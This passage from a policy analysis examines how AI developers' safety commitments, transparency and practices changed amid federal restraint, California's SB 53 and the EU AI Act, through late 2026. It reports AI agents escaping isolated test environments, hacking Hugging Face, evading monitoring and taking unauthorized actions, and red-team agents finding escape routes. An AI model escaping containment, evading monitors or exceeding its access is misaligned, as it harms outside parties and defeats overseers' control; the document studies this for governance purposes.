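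Developers may also share a reputation, as chemical companies did. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Outsiders may have had good reason to trust the companies more. Or the programme may have reassured outsiders and so protected companies from the consequences of each other's mistakes, which would weaken the pressure to prevent accidents.

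The speed of AI development makes the threat of a law less effective. If the rule's cost of 100 in the basic example is spread evenly over five years and the legislature needs three years to bring the rule into force, only 40 of that cost falls within the period the company is planning for. A 50 per cent chance of the rule then gives an expected cost of only 20, which is less than the voluntary measure costs. A developer that thinks the next two years will decide the competition may give very little weight to a slow legislature.

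Fast change also makes progress difficult to measure. A test that suited last year's model may reveal little about this year's, whereas a factory's emissions mean roughly the same thing each year. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law already made companies report emissions and serious accidents. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

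The most important difference is that some AI harms may never repeat. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 accidents to study, and insurers and managers can learn from such a record too. Leaked data and faulty answers happen often enough for customers and insurers to punish, so the accident results may apply to them reasonably well. An attack with an AI-designed biological weapon might happen once or not at all. Insurers would have no record to use in setting a price, and the damage could exceed anything a developer could pay. Precautions against such an attack look more like pollution control, which Responsible Care members did not improve without enforcement.

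### What the AI evidence can test

The channels lead to different expectations about what developers will do, and some of these could turn out to be wrong.

- If the regulatory threat drives safety practice, developers should loosen costly commitments after binding rules become less likely and tighten them after rules become more likely. Changes that follow no such pattern would count against this explanation.
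- If fear of being undercut matters more, changes should follow rivals' releases and rivals' own retreats, even while the chance of regulation stays the same. A company with a comfortable lead should loosen less.
- Developers should keep the safeguards that customers pay for, such as protection against data leaks, longer than those that mainly protect outsiders, such as delaying a release because of a remote catastrophic risk.
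- Weaker scrutiny should show up as late or thinner safety reports, and as a wider gap between what a company promised and what it did. A company that relaxes its published policy but tests just as much would be evidence that its practice depends on something else.
- When a disclosure or testing duty arrives, companies that were doing little should change most. If nobody changes anything except the wording of documents, the duty either copied existing practice or was too easy to satisfy.
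- If liability, reputation and staff are enough, developers should become more careful after a serious incident even where no new rule is likely, and should stay that way once public attention moves on.

The last prediction is the hardest to test, because a serious incident also makes new rules more likely. A developer that tightens its safeguards the next day may be worried about its customers, its employees or Congress. It helps to look at what developers do after a government rules out new legislation, including whether they keep paying for safeguards that their customers never see.

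## Did developers weaken their safety commitments while the government held back?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. Anthropic did this first, in October 2024, when Biden was still in office, so the change of government didn't start the trend. Anthropic weakened its commitments most in February 2026, and named the political climate as one reason.

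### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models would need stricter safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

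Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its limits substantially, after consulting governments.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic added a nearly opposite footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards on these grounds, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The policy otherwise kept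 the pledge to pause, and Anthropic promised to withdraw a model or delete its trained parameters if nothing milder would work.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended the general pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that this pace multiplied "effective" computing, which counts better methods as well as more chips, by 35 each year, so two years of progress in one would multiply it by about a thousand.

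If Anthropic has such a model and can't yet show that its safeguards are adequate, its commitments depend on the version of the policy and on its rivals.

| Anthropic's rivals | 2023 policy | 2024 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None is close | Pause | Pause | Delay |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until its own are as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an emergency | Pause, or lower the requirements and admit the danger | No promise to delay |
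| Nobody knows how close or careful they are | Pause | Pause | No promise to delay |

Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could relax only if it knew of a dangerous rival. Under version 3.0, it has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so uncertainty about rivals may well be the usual case.

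Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still pause voluntarily, and it wrote in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. But any company is free to pause, so outsiders can hold Anthropic to much less than they could under the old promise.

The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and why it considers the danger justified. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, it needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the company's governance. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them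 merely because it has failed to meet them.

Anthropic must show outside reviewers a nearly complete version of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. None of its models met that condition in February 2026, though it had begun trial reviews. According to Anthropic's update log (2026), the trust gained the power in April to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

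In its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomed the added transparency but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic itself credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, so it is reasonable to worry that companies may also copy a looser policy.

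### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. The second version, dated April 15, 2025, added a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals go ahead without them.

Under this clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It said it would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

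These conditions are stricter than a general right to match a rival, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a careless developer creates a 5 per cent yearly chance of a disaster, and four others respond by relaxing their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each of the four can fairly say its own contribution is small, yet together they raise the chance from 5 to about 7 per cent.

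The clause drew criticism at once, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risks. Fortune (2025) also reported a complaint that OpenAI had made it optional to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In the second version, released on February 4, 2025, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other organisations did. The company did not include OpenAI's list of conditions.

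DeepMind's clause appeared 15 days after President Trump took office, and OpenAI's 12 weeks after. Fifteen days is very little time for a large company to draft and approve a new policy, though Google had known the election result since November. Anthropic's clause came three weeks before that election and only 16 days after Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. DeepMind and OpenAI may have been responding to Washington, copying Anthropic, or reacting to the same competition.

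The companies also moved in different directions under the same administration. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. In September, DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework and extended its safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally. This difference suggests that federal restraint alone did not determine what companies promised.

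### What outside scores show

A company can change the text of its framework without changing what it does, so attempts to score companies' conduct are useful. One such attempt covers voluntary commitments made to the Biden White House. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments on matters such as outside testing, protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) and labeling AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

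Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The average for model weight security was only 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero means that a company published no evidence of keeping its promise, so a developer with excellent security that it never describes would score the same as one with none. The study shows that many companies disclosed little about promises they had made to a government that wanted more safety work. It has no earlier round of scores, so it can't show whether companies kept their promises less well after President Trump took office.

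Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025.

The fall fits the idea that companies disclose less when the government expects less of them. However, the researchers substantially revised their questions for the 2025 edition and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. New entrants can lower the average even if no company discloses less than before. If ten companies average 58 and three newcomers average 20, the overall average drops to 49.

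Meta's score roughly halved between the two editions, so new entrants don't explain the whole change. Meta published a long technical paper with its Llama 3 models in 2024 but none with Llama 4 in 2025. In the later edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, although both are American companies under the same federal government. The gap suggests that companies' own business choices matter a great deal.

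The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index shows a small improvement over the same period. Independent experts grade companies for the index on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C, and Meta's from F to D. No company got higher than a D in December 2025 for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans.

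These grades depend on judgement, and the questions and graders changed between editions, so a rise of half a grade doesn't mean much. But the institute wants stricter regulation and has no obvious reason to flatter the companies, so its results are at least some evidence against the view that safety practice collapsed in 2025. The transparency index can fall while these grades rise because many of the index's points concern training data and computing, which companies may hide from competitors while still improving their safety tests.

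### Safeguards that became stronger

In May 2025, after the federal government had turned against new rules, Anthropic activated ASL-3, its strictest set of safeguards to date. These include filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that its scaling policy pushed it to build better filters, that it could do so at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies have since adopted similar ones.

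These filters protect the public more than customers, and they can annoy a biologist who asks a harmless question. A developer that cared only about federal regulation and sales would have had little reason to add them that month. Anthropic may still have feared lawsuits or a damaged reputation, and it would have looked bad if it had released the model without the safeguards it had publicly promised.

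In the same month, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing a model. The company argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users who tricked a public model into ignoring its safeguards than from theft. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

Some developers published more about their tests. Anthropic's report on Claude 3, released in March 2024, was about 40 pages long, and its report on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. OpenAI's new framework added reports on how well the company's safeguards work, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to release these reports with each new model.

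But length is a poor measure of quality, and other evidence points the other way. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing even a short safety report on it. The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, some of that shortening may have happened under President Biden.

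Anthropic's newer, non-binding goals have had some effect too. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching research projects on unusually strong security and completing an internal study of how its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. But a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet, and launching a research project is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training a model.

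So developers mostly kept or improved the safeguards they had already built. The promises they weakened were mainly about what they would do with future, more dangerous models. A score of current practice would reflect little of that change, because those promises don't yet require any action.

### Why the commitments changed

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0: tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, there was "an anti-regulatory political climate", and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. To illustrate the third reason, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

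The remark about politics is the most direct evidence that federal restraint weakened a safety commitment, but it doesn't fit the simple model in which developers behave well to avoid being regulated. Anthropic said it had hoped that governments would be helping to bind the whole industry by the time its strictest safeguards were due, and they weren't. It didn't say that it felt safe from regulation. In the policy itself, Anthropic called this a collective action problem, because the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused and others did not. On this account, federal restraint weakens safety by leaving a careful company's rivals unregulated, even if that company wants to be regulated.

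This explanation warrants caution. Anthropic campaigns for federal safety rules, so it has an interest in blaming their absence. It also wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals go ahead, had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast about competition. And the federal government had never imposed binding safety duties on frontier models, under President Biden or President Trump, so only the prospect of such duties changed in 2025.

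Rising capability is at least as good an explanation for the timing. A promise to pause costs a company nothing while its models are far from the threshold, but could cost it billions once they are close. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, and said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. The promise would probably have become harder to keep around then whoever was president, although a credible federal rule for all developers would have reduced the cost of keeping it.

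Better knowledge explains some of the revisions. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between major tests from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval made its teams rush. It had also missed one deadline by three days. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't easily argue that they are safe, but passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous. A longer laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end.

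If Anthropic were only learning, it should sometimes have found that it had promised too little, and it sometimes did. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. But in the same revision it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. Poor tests also don't explain why a delay should depend on whether a rival is close behind. That condition looks more like a response to competition.

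Since January 2026, California has been able to hold developers to the frameworks they publish under its law, which also gave them a legal reason to promise less. This probably wasn't the main reason for version 3.0, because Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document. OpenAI also has a separate framework for California and EU law.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes. All three companies faced the same change of government while competition grew fiercer and their models became more capable, and there is no similar group of developers unaffected by that change. The dates show that competitor clauses did not begin under President Trump, and Anthropic's own account makes it likely that the lack of common rules contributed to the end of its pledge. It is much less certain that a different president would have saved the pledge. A president who wanted binding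 rules might still have failed to get them through Congress, leaving Anthropic with the same worry about its rivals.

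## Did safety practice change where binding rules arrived?

California and the EU have imposed safety duties on the same companies that the US government has mostly left alone. If a lack of rules makes developers less careful, they should be more careful about the things these laws cover. So far, the laws have clearly changed what developers write down and which officials can question them, but there is much less evidence that they have changed how developers test or secure their models.

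### What California's law added

SB 53's duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements* lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including the developer's use of outside testers and the risks from models it uses only internally.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, and may not lie about catastrophic risks or whether it follows its framework.

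Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that they made the internal-use summaries confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported that they also limited whistleblower protection to employees in critical safety roles, which leaves out contractors and temporary staff. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the penalty for a single violation is unlikely to deter it, though bad publicity might.

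### One document for the law and another for everything else

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework 13 days before California's SB 53 took effect. The company had supported the bill, and in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) it praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out safety measures. OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to TensorFeed, a minor website. Both companies kept their older frameworks as voluntary policies.

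SB 53 therefore led two leading developers to write new documents, but splitting promises between these documents and separate voluntary policies limits what the law can enforce. The law requires developers to comply with their published frameworks, and that duty probably does not cover a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. A company that misled the public about such a promise might still break other laws.

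Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause from its voluntary policy but kept its compliance framework in place. It might have done the same without any law, because publishing a framework costs very little and pausing could cost billions. The episode therefore doesn't establish that developers keep the commitments a law covers and abandon the rest.

A fairer comparison is with an easy action that the law leaves optional. Reporting a break-in by an AI agent is easy for a developer, apart from the embarrassment, and SB 53 rarely requires it if nobody gets hurt. AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. This suggests that companies don't disclose promptly just because it is easy.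 The evidence for the law's effect would be stronger if outsiders could see how promptly the same companies report the incidents it does cover.

### The law that missed the biggest incident

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). California does not appear to have brought a case over the alleged violation.

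A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This was a predictable result of the late amendment that made some incidents reportable only if they caused actual harm.

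A month later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had an obvious reason to look cooperative after the attack, but its request is also consistent with the idea that companies accept a burdensome precaution more readily when their rivals have to take it too.

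California sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). Both rest on general laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

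NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI admitted to more than 80 cases in which its agents got out of its control during tests, more than it had disclosed publicly. This doesn't mean that there were 80 successful cyberattacks.

Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state thus seems to have learned more about these failures from an investigation under general law than from SB 53's reporting duty. This only partly supports the argument that existing law is enough, because the investigation began after the attack. Officials might have learned of the danger sooner if there had been a duty to report smaller failures.

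The state is seeking civil penalties, any profits OpenAI made from misconduct, and a court order requiring the company to change its practices. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, they would total only $400,000, though it might count violations differently. The court order would matter far more, because it could require the monitoring that SB 53 left out.

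### Europe's duties and its code of practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

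A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

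According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), signatories to the EU's code must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk, whereas California's SB 53 requires a public framework. The two complement each other because the EU controls the content more closely and California lets more people read it.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework before the EU finished its code of practice, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework less than two months after Google said it would sign the code. The timing is consistent with the code having prompted DeepMind's change, though DeepMind may have had its own scientific reasons. OpenAI now has a binding duty under EU rules to address manipulation, which goes beyond its voluntary promises, but outsiders can't easily check how well it carries out that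 duty.

The comparison between signatories and Meta favours the code less clearly. Meta's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index rose about as much during 2025 as OpenAI's, although from a lower level. NPR reported that Anthropic, which signed the whole code, and Meta, which signed none of it, have both since said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Signing may matter less than the Act's duties, which apply whether or not a company signs.

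### What the Commission has done with its powers

In the year before August 2026, AI companies had duties under the EU AI Act that nobody could enforce. By the end of that year, more than 30 companies had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may not have been late, because the Act gives models already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Even so, it seems a legal duty alone didn't get every company to disclose.

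The AI Office sent those companies formal requests in late August. A second set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler described supervision before August as very cooperative. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he saw it from their side.

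*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many recent incidents they had had, where the incidents had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Unlike California's reporting duty, these questions don't depend on whether anyone was injured.

The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier developer yet. Several campaign groups and researchers have urged it to use all its powers. They also want the EU to build the capacity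 to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves.

### More than paperwork?

The leading developers already did much of what these laws require, so the laws may have changed little beyond the paperwork, but some of the duties were new. Before 2026 no developer had to send California a quarterly summary of internal risks. The duty to summarize training data also went against the industry's habit of keeping that data secret. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Companies are unlikely to sue over a duty to write down what they already publish, so resistance can be a rough sign that a rule requires real change, though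 not that the change makes anyone safer.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence on safety itself, and they aren't encouraging. OpenAI was subject to SB 53 and had signed the EU's code when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. NPR reported that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The laws clearly weren't enough to keep that test secure. They may still have prevented other failures. Agents were also becoming much more capable, so incidents could increase even if each developer became more careful.

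Very little research measures compliance directly. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their safety frameworks, partly because little information is public and there are no standard external audits. *Silent Revision* (2026) covers the narrower subject of undisclosed changes to these frameworks. Such a change could now break California's law if it is material, but a company could also disclose every change while its testing got worse.

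Bad measures can also show breaches where there are none. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that matches rules with real cases, marks the French company Mistral's documentation for a 2023 model as violating SB 53. The law didn't exist in 2023, and the text that the dataset treats as a rule is a finding in the bill's preamble, which puts no duty on anyone.

It may be too early to expect much from SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and officials checking their claims. They think California still needs better ways to assess models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will report each year on the incidents it is told about, but these reports will reveal little if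 attacks like the one on Hugging Face stay below the threshold.

### When one place's rules protect everyone

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply EU rules worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost more. AI safety work often fits this pattern. A developer trains a model once, so if it protects the trained parameters from theft to satisfy the EU, its American customers get the same protection. It could more easily limit other measures to Europe, such as a notice telling users they are talking to a chatbot.

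The effect of federal restraint is difficult to see when a developer sells the same model everywhere. Suppose a developer would otherwise spend 100 hours testing each model for dangerous capabilities, but an EU rule makes it spend 150. A researcher who compares the testing behind its American and European products will find 150 hours for both. She might conclude that federal restraint made no difference, when Americans were benefiting from a European rule.

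SB 53 also inspired the New York and Illinois laws, according to Singer and colleagues. Governor Newsom had presented it as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The two newer laws don't take effect until January 2027, so it isn't yet possible to see how companies respond once they are in force, although developers may already be preparing. In September 2026, the legislators behind all three laws asked developers to negotiate a safety pact with independent checks because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

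If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers that sell in the EU would still have to satisfy the AI Office. But the EU's code requires them to give their frameworks to that office, not to the American public. Americans might therefore keep some of the protection but lose their legal right to read the frameworks.

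## What did developers do after the 2026 incidents without new federal rules?

Starting in July 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* mentions incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even the best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face, hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Because there were no new federal rules and California required little reporting, the companies largely decided for themselves how to respond.

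How developers behaved from July to December 2026 is only a rough test of self-restraint, because they may also have been responding to outside pressure. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, and California sued OpenAI in November.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on August 28. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company acted after the Hugging Face attack and after early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

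Some of the changes were meant to outlast the pause. OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring to more of what its models do with tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious breach is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

These measures didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found several ways out, including routes to the live internet, though OpenAI said none was both easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet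 Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on October 22, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

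OpenAI also held back a finished product, saying on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The Standard called this a cancellation and said the model was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions. The Korea Times called it a delay and attributed it to safety concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. The next day OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price, so it gave up some revenue but still had something new to sell. Only people with inside access can check why OpenAI held Astra back.

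### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed model

After disclosing three incidents of its own in July, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

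On November 30, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters better and to bring the model's behaviour closer to what the company intends. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

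Anthropic is also trying out a voluntary 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make the next generation more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is evidently willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to wait too.

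These measures may not last. Amodei presented them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic still released two new products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, according to the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's pace is a METR report published on November 5, based on internal data from mid-August to late October and interviews with employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research.

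A six-week delay is small next to that acceleration. Even if it stopped all progress for six weeks of a year, the other 46 weeks at the doubled speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks did before. The actual delay stops much less, because other research goes on. But METR's data mostly predate the delay, so they can't show whether Anthropic has slowed since.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing exactly what drove the acceleration would help other developers go faster. This is plausible, but he acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping those details secret.

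### Letting evaluators in

On September 12, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

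Anthropic had started to keep the promise by mid-October. Six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. These terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

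Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. CNA reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Because both companies choose their own reviewers, an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to.

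OpenAI moved more slowly. On October 9 it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and promised details in the coming weeks, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised both companies for letting evaluators in but thought they were giving less than the employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's terms support this criticism, since they don't give evaluators the model's design, which employees on some teams would know. Even so, evaluator access is the only voluntary measure that could make the others verifiable, and it was operating at Anthropic by the end of November. A company could end this access whenever it chose, although doing so would attract attention.

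### Google, Meta and xAI

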